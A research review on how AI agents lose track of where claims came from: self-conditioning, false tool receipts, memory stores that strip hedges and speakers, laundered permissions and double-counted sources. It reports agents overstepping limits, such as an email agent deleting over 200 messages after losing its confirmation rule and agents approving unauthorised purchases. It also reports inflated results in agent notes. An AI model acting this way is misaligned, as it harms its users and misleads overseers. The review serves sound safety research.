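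At least one external label made a clear difference in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Repetition alone explained little of this, since the rate rose by only about 7 points when the researchers repeated the claim at the same point but still presented it as the model's reasoning. With Qwen2.5, setting the claim apart with brackets or a plain tag raised the rate from 17 percent to between 33 and 40 percent. The memory block, which also had the system role, raised it to 70 percent.

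Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but had not learned to reject part of their own reasoning. This fits Tsui's explanation, because ordinary training contains many examples of answering other people's claims but few of withdrawing one's own.

The labels had much less effect on the final answers. Models often recalculated the right result without mentioning the false claim, so the relabelling mainly made them point out the error. This may not matter for a single sum, but in a longer task, a false claim that nobody has rejected stays in the transcript, where a later step could use it.

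### Misattribution and over-trust

These results complicate the idea that an agent should simply be better at recognising its own output. If a harness repeats the model's 10 percent guess in a message labelled as the user's, the model may question the figure, which it should have done anyway. But it may also wrongly tell the library manager that she supplied it.

Misattribution (getting a claim's source wrong) and over-trust (relying on a claim too much) therefore need different remedies:

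| Where the agent says the 10 percent came from | What it does with the figure | Fault | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own guess | Asks the heating engineer to confirm it | None | |
| Its own guess | Signs a fixed gas contract based on it | Over-trust | A fresh estimate made without seeing the guess; training on corrections |
| The manager | Asks the heating engineer to confirm it | Misattribution | Intact role tags; looking up the source in the log |
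| The manager | Signs a fixed gas contract based on it | Both | Both kinds of remedy |

The false label would raise the agent's score on a test of only the final decision but lower it on a test of only source attribution.

External labels don't always make a model more sceptical, either. Chen and colleagues also planted false claims in tasks that the models had previously solved. Qwen2.5 adopted a claim about 83 percent of the time when the claim appeared in the model's own reasoning, and at most 3.3 percent of the time when it was labelled as external. When they added a sentence telling the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the model adopted claims from the memory block 70 percent of the time. Likewise, an agent told to accept the manager's figures might trust its own guess more if it mistook that guess for one of hers.

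A harness can get some of the benefit without a false label by sending the claim to a second agent for review. Tsui suggests this because the claim really is external to the reviewer. If the harness also records which agent wrote the claim, the review preserves the claim's provenance.

### Adding a correction or rewriting the mistake

When someone finds a mistake in an agent's transcript, they could add a correction or rewrite the history so that the mistake never appears. A rewritten history gives the model no errors to imitate. However, agents also change files and databases, and editing the transcript doesn't undo those changes.

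Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of edit in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent looks up values with tools and enters them in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals or venues. They took 319 runs in which the agent had entered a wrong value, froze each with the grid as it stood, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. Other models had produced the runs, so GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were continuing a history that only looked like their own.

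Each model continued each run with four versions of the transcript, and the grid contained the wrong value in all four. The recovery score is the share of the next few entries needing work that were right at the end. The scored entries usually included the wrong one.

| Version of the transcript | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake | 50.1% |
| Original plus a neutral note | 50.6% |
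| Original plus a truthful note | 65.8% |
| Rewritten, so that the agent appears to have entered the right value | 43.7% |

The truthful note identified the mistaken action, gave the correct value and stated that the grid was still wrong. In the library task, an equivalent note would state that the agent had entered 48,000 in the budget spreadsheet instead of the report's figure of 84,000, and that the spreadsheet still needed fixing. The rewritten transcript would instead show the agent entering 84,000 and the tool confirming it, while the spreadsheet still contained 48,000.

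The neutral note tests whether adding any message changes what the model does, since a user message near the end of a transcript could prompt the model to recheck its work regardless of the message's content. The note had the same role, position and number of tokens as the truthful one, but stated that it held no guidance and no details of earlier steps. It made almost no difference to recovery, so the 15-point gain from the truthful note must come from its content. On another benchmark, a similar neutral note raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by nearly 7 points, so testers can't assume that such a note has no effect.

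The comparison with the neutral note leaves open which part of the truthful note's content helped. In a separate set of runs, a note with only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the original transcript, and the full note raised it by 16.5. A note that identified the mistake without giving the correct value had no clear effect. Most of the benefit therefore depended on someone already knowing the correct value, and often no one does when an agent is working.

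The loss from rewriting is harder to explain. The rewritten transcript contained the correct value, so a model that merely copied values from its history should have done better with it. One explanation is that models treat the history as a list of finished work and don't return to entries marked as done. But nearly two thirds of the loss was on other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part.

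The two edits also differ in who appeared to write them. The true note came from the user, while the false rewritten action appeared to be the agent's own. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the user role alone could have made the note more effective. Separating the effects of truth and apparent authorship would require two more versions, one with a false note from the user and one with a true statement in the agent's own turn.

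Deleting a mistake has its own drawback, because the model also loses the warning not to repeat it. In *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026), very small models repeated a failed tool call most often when the harness deleted the failed attempt and restarted them from a clean transcript.

### When the receipt is wrong

In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues changed the real state as well as the transcript. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that an agent controls by writing code, and froze each run just after the agent had changed something in an app's database. They then made the receipt, the message returned by the tool, report either success or failure, and independently either kept the change in the database or removed it. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed the whole task, across 1,040 runs.

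| State of the database | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change is there | 48.8% | 38.5% |

The same success receipt lowered the success rate by 17 points when it was false and raised it by 10 when it was true. An agent that always checked the database would have done equally well with either receipt. The 27-point difference between these effects measures how much the receipt's value depended on whether it was true. The researchers repeated the experiment with six more models, and the difference was positive at the 95 percent confidence level in seven of the eight models tested, all except GPT-4o mini.

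After a success receipt, the models repeated the request 53 percent of the time when the change was missing and 10 percent when it was there, so they often detected the missing change despite the receipt. A false failure receipt could lead an agent to repeat a completed action, such as paying a bill twice. In the tasks where the original step had added a record to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same record again in 51 percent of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4 percent after a true success receipt.

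The failure receipt included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success receipt was the app's usual confirmation. Part of the difference may come from that wording, and a test using receipts with matching content would measure how much.

Reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning in the running-total task and most of the blind spot in Tsui's task. But GPT-5.5 reasoned during these runs, and its success still depended heavily on whether the receipt was true. A model can recalculate a sum from numbers in its transcript, but it has to check the database to find out whether a change is there.

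## How summaries and stored memories lose their sources

In most of the experiments so far, the model could still read the transcript, even if someone had edited it. But an agent that starts a new session often has only what an earlier session stored. Many memory products use a language model to read each conversation and write short statements for later use. This step, called consolidation, can make a claim sound more certain than it was and leave out who made it.

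### From a remark to a stored fact

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) examines how two such products, mem0 and LangMem, store users' remarks. In one example, a user complains about a broken coffee machine and mentions that Alice "made admin last Friday." mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." LangMem stored "Alice was promoted to admin last week." Neither record shows that this was an aside from one user, and "last week" will point to the wrong week when an agent reads it a month later.

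Kwon's main measure was how often a store kept the claim but not who made it. Both products did this every time. The control could not, because it saves each message word for word with its speaker.

The five remarks in this test lost their speaker and casual setting, but none contained a "probably" or "I think" to begin with, although Kwon calls them hedged. A smaller test of a third product, Zep, is better evidence about hedges. In a test with twelve invented people, Zep never recorded "probably an admin" as fact, but for eleven of them it recorded a promotion as fact when the message had said "rumor has it". It did keep the original message alongside.

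When an agent later needs the fact, the store usually finds it by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. In the embedding model that Kwon used with mem0, a statement that someone was "probably" an admin scored 0.91 for similarity to the flat claim, and a confident paraphrase scored 0.90, where 1 means identical. If a store holds hedged and flat versions of a claim, a similarity search can't be relied on to return the hedged one.

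### Seven wordings of one false claim

To find out what agents respond to, Kwon left out the store and put a claim directly into the prompt of an agent that approves access requests. The clearance levels, from lowest to highest, are viewer, editor, admin and owner. Alice was a viewer, but every version of the claim gave her clearance as admin. The table shows how many of 72 requests each model wrongly granted.

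| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: her clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, credited to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, credited to a "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
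| "A user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the prompt stated a claim flatly, naming its source made almost no difference, except that Haiku was more careful when the claim came from a user. Expressing doubt about the claim reduced wrong grants in every model. When Alice really was an admin but the prompt flatly called her a viewer, the three models tested refused every legitimate request, so the wrong grants weren't just due to a general willingness to grant requests.

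The 81 percent score recurs because it was the maximum the test allowed. Kwon drew the requests from a preset mix, and an agent that always treated Alice as an admin would wrongly grant 81 percent of them. The result shows that no model resisted the flat claim, but it doesn't measure how strongly each of the five relied on it. The maximum was 72 percent in a test with mem0's stored record, and 38 percent in a second task, where an agent approved expenses against an inflated budget. Only scores below the maximum show differences between the models.

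Flat claims had already reached the maximum rate, so the experiment also could not detect any added effect from an authoritative source. Crediting a hedged claim to such a source, for example a system of record that lists Alice as "probably" an admin, would show whether naming the source raises the rate.

Some expressions of doubt barely reduced the number of requests the models granted. When told that Alice was "reportedly" an admin, four of the five models granted as many requests as when this was stated as fact, and Llama granted 68 percent. Kwon then read the reasons three of the models gave. When granting access, GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt, while Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19 cases. Sonnet's failure is over-trust, because its reasons acknowledged that the evidence was weak. GPT-5.4, a newer model, wrongly granted only 5 percent of requests when the claim was this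 kind of hearsay.

### When the claim was once true

A stored fact can also be wrong when everyone has told the truth. Kwon wrote conversations about Alice, who really had become an admin but later lost the role. When the same conversation mentioned the loss, mem0 and LangMem both updated their records, and Sonnet did not wrongly grant any of 16 requests. When she lost the role outside the conversation, both products still listed her as an admin. Sonnet then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0's record and 12 of 16 with LangMem's.

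Keeping the original wording would not have prevented this, because the remark was accurate when the user made it and the store never received a correction. A date would at least show a later agent that the information is old and may need checking.

### Warnings, labels and a second source

A common remedy is to tag stored items as unverified. When Kwon added such a tag to mem0's record, wrong grants fell from 72 percent to between 28 and 52 percent, and the tag helped Sonnet least. In another test, which placed the claim directly in the prompt, a similar tag helped Sonnet most, cutting its wrong grants from 77 to 18 percent, but had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. A tag that works in one setup may therefore fail in another, even with the same model.

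Kwon's explanation is that the tag leaves a confident sentence intact, so models can ignore the tag and act on the sentence. But "recorded but never verified" stopped nearly all wrong grants in the seven-wording test, and it is not obvious why those words worked so much better than a tag with much the same meaning. Comparing the effect of the same words inside the claim and beside it would test the explanation.

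A stronger warning told the agent not to trust the record and to escalate any decision that depended on it to a person. The five models then made no wrong grants, but they also escalated every request when the stored clearance was correct. They were following the instruction, since the record was their only information about Alice's clearance.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote pairs of conversations that contained the same claim, such as where the user lives. In one version the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from a source the user had never endorsed, such as a third-party report. A later task called for an action based on the claim, such as updating the user's profile. The action was allowed only if the user had stated the claim. The table shows the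 average results for seven models.

| What the agent received | Took the action when it shouldn't | Took the action when it should |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a label for what it may authorise | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Both the description and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

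The general warning halved both right and wrong actions because it was the same for every item and so couldn't help the agent choose between them. Describing the source helped a little. The label helped most, probably because it differed between items and the agent didn't have to work out what a third-party report may be used for.

The researchers had written those labels by hand, but an automatic version also worked. A model picked the message that best supported each stored item, and ordinary software turned that message's role into a label. In a test of the whole process, wrong actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while right actions barely changed, from 139 to 140.

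This method depends on the message's role being correct. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every one inserted the model's summary as a user message, so this mislabelling isn't limited to home-made harnesses.

A second source lets the agent check the claim itself. Kwon gave three models a staff directory that listed Alice's real clearance, and they decided all 30 requests correctly without escalating any. They did so even without a warning about the memory, so the result came from the directory. However, the prompt called the directory authoritative, and it was always right in this test. It would not have helped if someone had filled it in from the same remark about Alice.

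### A decision that outlives the policy behind it

An agent can also store conclusions it drew from a bad record. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested this with Graphiti, a memory system that marks outdated facts as invalid instead of deleting them. They loaded it with a withdrawn policy and its replacement. In one of nine scenarios, the old policy allowed staff to send personal data to outside vendors and the new one forbade it. An agent then had to decide whether to allow such an export.

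Graphiti returned both policies, with the withdrawn one first. The agent saw only their text, without the invalid mark or the dates, and followed the withdrawn policy in 358 of 810 trials (44.2 percent). When a filter removed records marked invalid before passing the results to the agent, the agent never followed the withdrawn policy.

The agent needed to know whether the policy still applied. Checking where the record came from would not have helped, because the withdrawn policy did come from the organisation.

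In the write-back experiment, an agent first made its decision without the filter. Whenever it chose the unsafe action, the researchers stored that decision in Graphiti, either directly as a finished record or through its normal ingestion, in which a model extracts facts from text. New agents then handled three related tasks in turn, with the filter on.

| How the decision was stored | Still current afterwards | Unsafe on first task | Unsafe on second task | Unsafe on third task |
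|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 356 of 356 | 71.6% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| Normal ingestion | 22 of 358 | 7.5% | 7.8% | 12.8% |

With direct storage, the filter removed the old policy but left the decision based on it, because nobody had marked the decision invalid. Later agents read an approval that looked current.

Normal ingestion stored only 43 of 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as out of date, leaving 22 current. The next agent also chose the unsafe action in 19 of those 22 runs, but in only 8 of the other 336, where no current record of the decision remained. A decision that survived was therefore at least as harmful as one stored directly (86 percent of runs against 71.6 percent on the first task).

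This low survival rate is specific to Graphiti, and Shen and colleagues don't explain why it kept so few decisions. Discarding decisions isn't always desirable, since an organisation may want a record of what its agents decided. An application that deliberately saves every decision would be closer to the direct version.

Without the filter, later agents acted unsafely in 96 to 98 percent of the runs with direct storage. These runs include only cases in which the first agent had already chosen the unsafe action, so their scenarios and models were more prone to the error from the start. Much of the rise from the original 44.2 percent could come from that selection. The results with the filter don't have this problem, because the filter had prevented every unsafe action before the agent's decision entered the store.

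### Permissions and decisions that nobody gave

Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested whether a model that maintains an agent's memory adds permissions that nobody granted, even without an attacker. In one case, a buyer was allowed to order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, and an approver later limited this to lunches. An accounting record then listed the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. This category didn't authorize any purchases, but the model added refreshments to the stored permission. A second model, given only the memory, then ordered $6,000 worth of refreshments.

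Seven models wrote memories for tasks in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance, and a second model worked from those memories. When the first models read the whole history before writing, the second model carried out about 1 percent of unauthorised requests. When they updated their notes after each session without rereading earlier sessions, the rate rose to 15 percent with free-text notes and 28 percent with structured records. The structured records listed their sources, so listing a source did not by itself prevent the second model from carrying out unauthorised requests.

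To check whether the memory was the cause, Cerruti and colleagues tested the second model on requests that a false record appeared to permit. It carried them out in 99.0 percent of trials. After the researchers corrected the memory and changed nothing else, it carried them out in 1 of 390 trials.

Some of the false permissions came from the agent's own words. In a further test, the researchers added a line after each request in the history stating what the agent had decided, then had the writer update the memory. The writers created 171 permission records that cited only these lines, compared with 4 when the added lines were neutral notices. This is a failure of reality monitoring in storage, because the agent's own output became evidence of someone else's permission. Unauthorised actions rose by less than 3 percentage points, but the second model carried out legitimate requests 14 points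 less often, partly because genuine permissions had disappeared from memory.

Compaction can also remove restrictions on what an agent may do. Cerruti and colleagues describe a case from February 2026 in which compaction shortened an email agent's transcript and dropped its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

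In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Ward (2026) describes a case from everyday work, where he runs several agents that share a document store. While reading one agent's reasoning, he saw it credit him with a decision he had never made, which was the opposite of what he wanted. The agent couldn't tell where the statement came from, and Ward concluded that an earlier agent had written it. He has seen this a few times and believes that agents stop questioning a decision once it is attributed to a human. This is one person's account and doesn't establish how often the problem occurs. Kwon's experiment can't confirm or rule out his belief, because the flat claims in it had already reached the maximum.

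Numbers can lose their origin in the same way. In *Beyond Memory*, Moreira and Sweet (2026) describe agents recording projections in project notes as if they were measurements. Their most detailed case, from a web-scraping project, is slightly different. The software counted any reply from the model as an answer, even replies such as "not visible on this page", so the notes recorded 20 of 20 questions answered in each of two experiments. An audit found evidence for only 14 and 12 of these answers, and new runs with corrected software gave 18 for each experiment. The researchers could audit the results without repeating the experiments because the project had kept every reply as well as the totals.

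### What a stored note needs

In the library task, the note contained only the expected gas use of 92,400 kilowatt-hours. Each of the losses above calls for something more in the note:

| What the note carries | What can happen without it | Example for the library |
|---|---|---|
| The original wording, including any doubt | A guess or rumour becomes a flat fact | Use will "probably rise by about 10 percent" |
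| Who or what produced the claim, with a link to the original message or result | The agent's own idea becomes the user's decision | The model's estimate; the manager gave no percentage |
| What the claim was based on, and how | A conclusion outlives a source that someone has withdrawn | 84,000 from the energy report, raised by 10 percent |
| When it was written, and whether anything has replaced it | An old fact looks current | Written in October; check again before winter |
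| What it covers and what it may be used for | A narrow permission grows, or a rough figure settles a firm commitment | For the draft budget, not for a gas contract |

The information in the third row would have helped in the write-back experiment, because software could have used it to withdraw each decision along with the policy behind it. Shen and colleagues didn't test this, and nobody seems to have tested all five kinds of information together.

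The harness can fill in dates and links more reliably than the model can, because it handles the original messages. Similarly, each log entry in Moreira and Sweet's system names a person and an agent, and the person's name must come from the project's settings so that the agent can't invent it. But the person's name shows only whose session it was. A later agent could check a decision credited to Ward only if the note pointed to the message in which he made it.

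The model still has to record a statement's wording and scope, and instructions only partly help. When Kwon told the model that writes to a memory store to keep any doubt or attribution, wrong grants based on casual remarks fell from 45 to 10 percent, and the model still recorded unqualified statements from reliable sources without adding doubt. Cerruti and colleagues told their memory-writing models to record only permissions that an authorised approver had given. Unauthorised actions fell from 46 to 12 percent in finance but rose from 10 to 20 percent in cybersecurity, because the models more often produced updates that the software rejected, which left old permissions in place.

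Strict rules about sources can also block legitimate actions. Cerruti and colleagues deleted every permission record that cited anyone without the authority to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5 to 7.3 percent, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1 to 53.2 percent, because many valid permissions also cited a colleague. Some false permissions remained because they cited the right approver but gave the wrong scope.

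Rebuilding the memory from the full history worked better. When the writers did this every three sessions, unauthorised actions fell from 28 to 4 percent on average and legitimate actions didn't suffer, though the writers had to read up to three times as much text. The benefit can be short-lived. In one check on the purchasing tasks, unauthorised actions were at 2.5 percent when the rebuild came last and at 48.1 percent when two ordinary updates followed it.

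A store can also avoid mislabelling a claim by not keeping it. Zhan and colleagues tested 49 combinations of memory-writing instructions and models, and in 48 of them at least one claim gained authority that its source didn't have. The exception stored none of the 350 claims in question. Across all combinations, the stores left out 74 percent of such claims, gave 18 percent too much authority and kept only 8 percent with their source intact. The store that kept none of them would have scored best on a test that counted only mislabelled claims.

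## Counting one source as several

Sources that repeat a claim corroborate it only if they could have been wrong independently of each other. The library's energy report, the newsletter that quotes it and the agent's note all depend on one gas meter, so their agreement is not corroboration.

### The arithmetic of double counting

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. An agent then reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 3, which gives 3 to 1, or a 75 percent chance that the claim is true.

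Four such reports from independent sources would each multiply the odds by 3:

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

Odds of 81 to 1 mean a 98.8 percent chance that the claim is true. But if the last three reports are copies of the first, they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true. The copies therefore don't change the odds, and the chance stays at 75 percent. An agent that counts all four reports as independent puts its chance of being wrong at 1 in 82, when it is actually 1 in 4.

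The reports themselves may not show whether they are independent or copied. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) considers two matching reports, each from a source that is right 70 percent of the time. The claim has a 70 percent chance of being true if one report is a copy of the other, and an 84.5 percent chance if they are independent. Because the wording is identical in both cases, any estimate based only on the wording must be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

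Many sources are neither copies nor fully independent. For *m* reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, the number of independent reports they are worth is

m_eff = m ÷ [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

Suppose four agents each estimate the library's gas use from the same energy report. Half the variance in their errors comes from the report and half from their own misreadings, so the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5. The four estimates are equivalent to 4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.6, independent ones. A hundred estimates would be equivalent to just under 2, because rereading the report doesn't correct its mistakes.

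The formula is exact for numerical estimates whose errors follow a bell curve with equal variances and correlations. For other evidence it is an approximation, and *Split the Labor* (2026), which uses it to discount sources with a common origin, calls it exact only at the two extremes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out the exact values for three matching yes-or-no reports that are each right 65 percent of the time. The formula gives them slightly too much weight:

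| Correlation between reports | Exact worth in independent reports | Worth according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Telling a model to count each source once is therefore right when a source's reports are copies, but too strict otherwise. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and stated how reliable and how dependent the reports were. In 744 cases, the errors in each source's reports were independent, so every report deserved full weight. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right in these cases. With it, they followed the rule every time, and their probabilities were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies.

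Bara measured how much harm double counting does when the reports come from a real model. A small Claude model read invented memos about a company's quarterly revenue and estimated the total. Bara then pooled its estimates with a formula that treated them as independent and calculated a range that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. With one estimate, the range contained it 94 percent of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, that fell to 26 percent, because the range kept shrinking while the pooled estimates hardly improved.

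When 16 estimates came from 16 separate memos, the same formula did well, at 93 percent. The overconfidence came from the formula, since nobody asked the model how sure it was. But the model also tended to misread a given memo the same way each time, with a correlation of about 0.72 between its reading errors, so asking several copies of one model to check a document may add much less than the number of copies suggests.

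### How an agent confirms its own guess

An agent can make this error using only its own records. Suppose the library agent saves its 10 percent guess in a note and in a planning document for the manager. A month later, in a new session, the agent finds the note in the memory store and the planning document in the shared folder. It reports that two sources agree on 10 percent.

If the new session also makes its own estimate, it will probably arrive at a similar figure, because the same model is working from the same training, and there will now seem to be three sources. If the original guess deserved odds of 3 to 1, counting it three times gives 27 to 1, or 96 percent. The guess deserved some weight because it drew on what the model learned in training about heating and opening hours, but the copies should have added nothing to that weight.

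A citation check would pass both sources because both contain the figure. To see that they should count as one source, a checker would need a record of how the figure got into each.

Bara calls a report that adds no information to those already collected an "epistemic Sybil", after the Sybil attack in computer security, in which one person poses as many. Multi-agent systems can easily create such reports, for example by sending one document to five agents and counting their votes, or by passing one agent's answer to another and then consulting both. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related loop, in which an agent grades its own past answers and the grades affect which answers it reuses. The agent can keep reusing a wrong answer that it graded highly, even though nothing outside the agent confirmed it.

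### When repetition persuades more than new evidence

Language models seem to give weight to repetition. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduced GroupQA, a set of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions with 15,058 web documents that argue for one answer or the other. Four models first answered without documents. Naphade then gave them up to ten passages that opposed their answer, either taken from different documents or reworded from a single one. The table shows how often the models changed their answers on a sample of 200 questions.

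| Model | Different documents | Rewordings of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

All four models changed their answers more often after reading one argument reworded many times than after reading several different arguments. When a model did change its answer, though, it needed fewer different documents (about 1.3 to 1.5 on average) than rewordings (1.7 to 2.2). For Llama, repetition became the stronger influence only as the number of passages grew.

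Another model wrote the rewordings, which may have been clearer than the original web text, so the writing could explain part of the difference. The effect also shrank when the models started with one passage on each side of the question. Llama then responded more to different documents, although some smaller models still responded more to repetition. All four models are now old.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that repetition could reverse a model's preference for the more credible of two sources, and that prompt instructions didn't fully prevent this.

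The way software divides text into records can also affect how much weight a model gives it. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, kept the same 160 words in the same order and changed only how many records they appeared in. When they split text from one source into four records, four small open models favoured its side by 10 to 33 percentage points more. When they merged text from four sources into one record, the models favoured that side by 9 to 32 points less. A memory store that cuts long documents into pieces may therefore give a document more influence just because it is long.

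### Tracing five pages to one guess

The passages in GroupQA didn't show who had copied whom. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave models that information and tested whether they used it. In a scenario from its pilot set, a user asks for the melting point of Karneth bronze, an alloy that doesn't exist, and how well established the figure is. Four authoritative-looking pages give 924 °C, and each cites only a fifth page, a hobbyist's blog post. In the post, the hobbyist admits to never getting a clean thermometer reading and says the figure is a hunch. GPT-4o-mini answered that the figure was well established because it was "widely documented across multiple sources".

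The main benchmark, published in November 2026, has 100 such weak-origin scenarios. Each has five pages about an invented person, place or thing, and each page lists which of the others it cites. In some scenarios the pages form a single chain, in some they all cite the origin directly, and in others two chains look separate but end at the same page. Of the 100 scenarios, 96 have a matched control in which at least two independent primary records support the same claim.

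The laundering rate is the share of weak-origin scenarios in which a model presents the claim as an established fact. A model can repeat the claim without laundering it if it says the evidence is weak. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the answers. Five people labelled a sample, and their majority verdict on whether an answer presented the claim as established matched the judge's every time.

Of the twelve models, seven had laundering rates between 29 and 96 percent, and five had rates between 0 and 5 percent. Those five also accepted 79 to 100 percent of the controls, so they weren't rejecting everything. The quality of the evidence hardly affected the answers of GPT-4o-mini, which accepted 96 percent of the weak claims and all of the well-supported ones.

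All the models could act on a plain warning. When a page had an editor's note saying that the figure was unverified and came from one unsupported source, no model's rate was above 4 percent.

The exact rates depend on the scenarios. Claude Opus wrote the original scenarios and GPT-5.5 checked them, and both models also took the test. When o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a new set, the five models with low rates laundered nothing. But the average rate of the five commercial models with high rates fell from 67 percent to 31 percent on one new set and 39 percent on the other.

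### Changing only the citation links

A low laundering rate doesn't prove that a model followed the citations, because the model may just have responded to the blogger's admission that the claim was a hunch. Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of page sets, all in the same neutral style. The two sets in a pair differed only in two citation links, which determined whether the pages all led back to a single registry entry or to two independent ones. The last two columns of the table show how often each model called the claim established.

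| Model | Laundering rate in the main test | Controls accepted | One registry entry | Two registry entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98 | 98 |
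| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0 | 50 |

(Opus answered 99 pairs, having refused one in which the invented name matched a real explosive.)

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus changed their answers decisively when the links changed. Haiku and Sonnet had almost never laundered a claim in the main test, but here they accepted most of the claims that rested on one entry. When the researchers rewrote the registry entries as personal notes whose writers admitted to guessing, no model accepted more than 4% of the claims, however they were linked. Haiku and Sonnet had apparently been responding to wording in the origin that said it was weak.

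That kind of caution fails when the caveat is missing, as it is in memory stores that remove caveats. In a pilot with 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini laundered none of the claims when every page kept the caveat and 23 when it received only confident copies. Haiku's count rose from 0 to 5.

The neutral pages have a weakness as a test, because one registry entry may be enough to settle the question. If a town's official register gives its founding year, a reasonable person might consider the year established without a second record. A model that applies the same standard would accept both versions even if it had read every link. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that a model's threshold for accepting a claim can hide its sensitivity to the links.

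Measuring a model's confidence instead of its verdict would reduce this problem. *GraphEcho* (2026) measures how much confidence rises when one source reaches the model by five paths instead of one, and how much further it rises when the five paths come from five sources. If the model counts copies correctly, the first increase should be near zero and the second above zero.

### Knowing about a shared source without using it

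Some models could trace the links when asked but ignored them when answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified and counted the origins in 84 of the 100 one-entry sets and 97 of the two-entry sets, but it called the claim established 98 times for each type of set.

GPT-4o-mini had trouble both identifying a claim's origin and recognizing what kind of source it was. Jiao and colleagues gave it progressively more help on 30 weak-origin scenarios. With the full map of citations written out, it still laundered 22 of them. It laundered 6 when they told it which page was the origin, and none when they told it what kind of source the claim rested on.

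The explanations in the answers are consistent with models counting one source as several. Among the six models with the highest rates, 79 percent of the laundered answers cited agreement between several sources as a reason to believe the claim. In the test with neutral pages, one Haiku answer named both registry entries and called them "a chain of independent sources".

The same gap appears with real medical evidence, where one clinical trial often produces several papers. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave models the first report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. The models then had to say whether a later paper from STRIVE or a paper from a separate trial, ARISE, was independent of the first report. GPT-5.5 chose the ARISE paper in all ten attempts. But when a separate task asked it to assess the combined evidence from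 the first report and the later STRIVE paper, it marked the later paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts.

Krishna and colleagues found the same result for an asthma drug and a kidney disease drug. GPT-5.5 recognised exact repeats as duplicates every time, so only the new paper about an old trial misled it.

The first task may have been easier because the model saw two papers side by side, with instructions to check whether they were independent. In the second task, it saw one new paper and no question about the paper's trial. Agents at work are usually in the second situation. GPT-5.5 is one of the three models that responded to citation links in LaunderBench, so skill at following explicit links may not extend to noticing that two papers report on the same patients.

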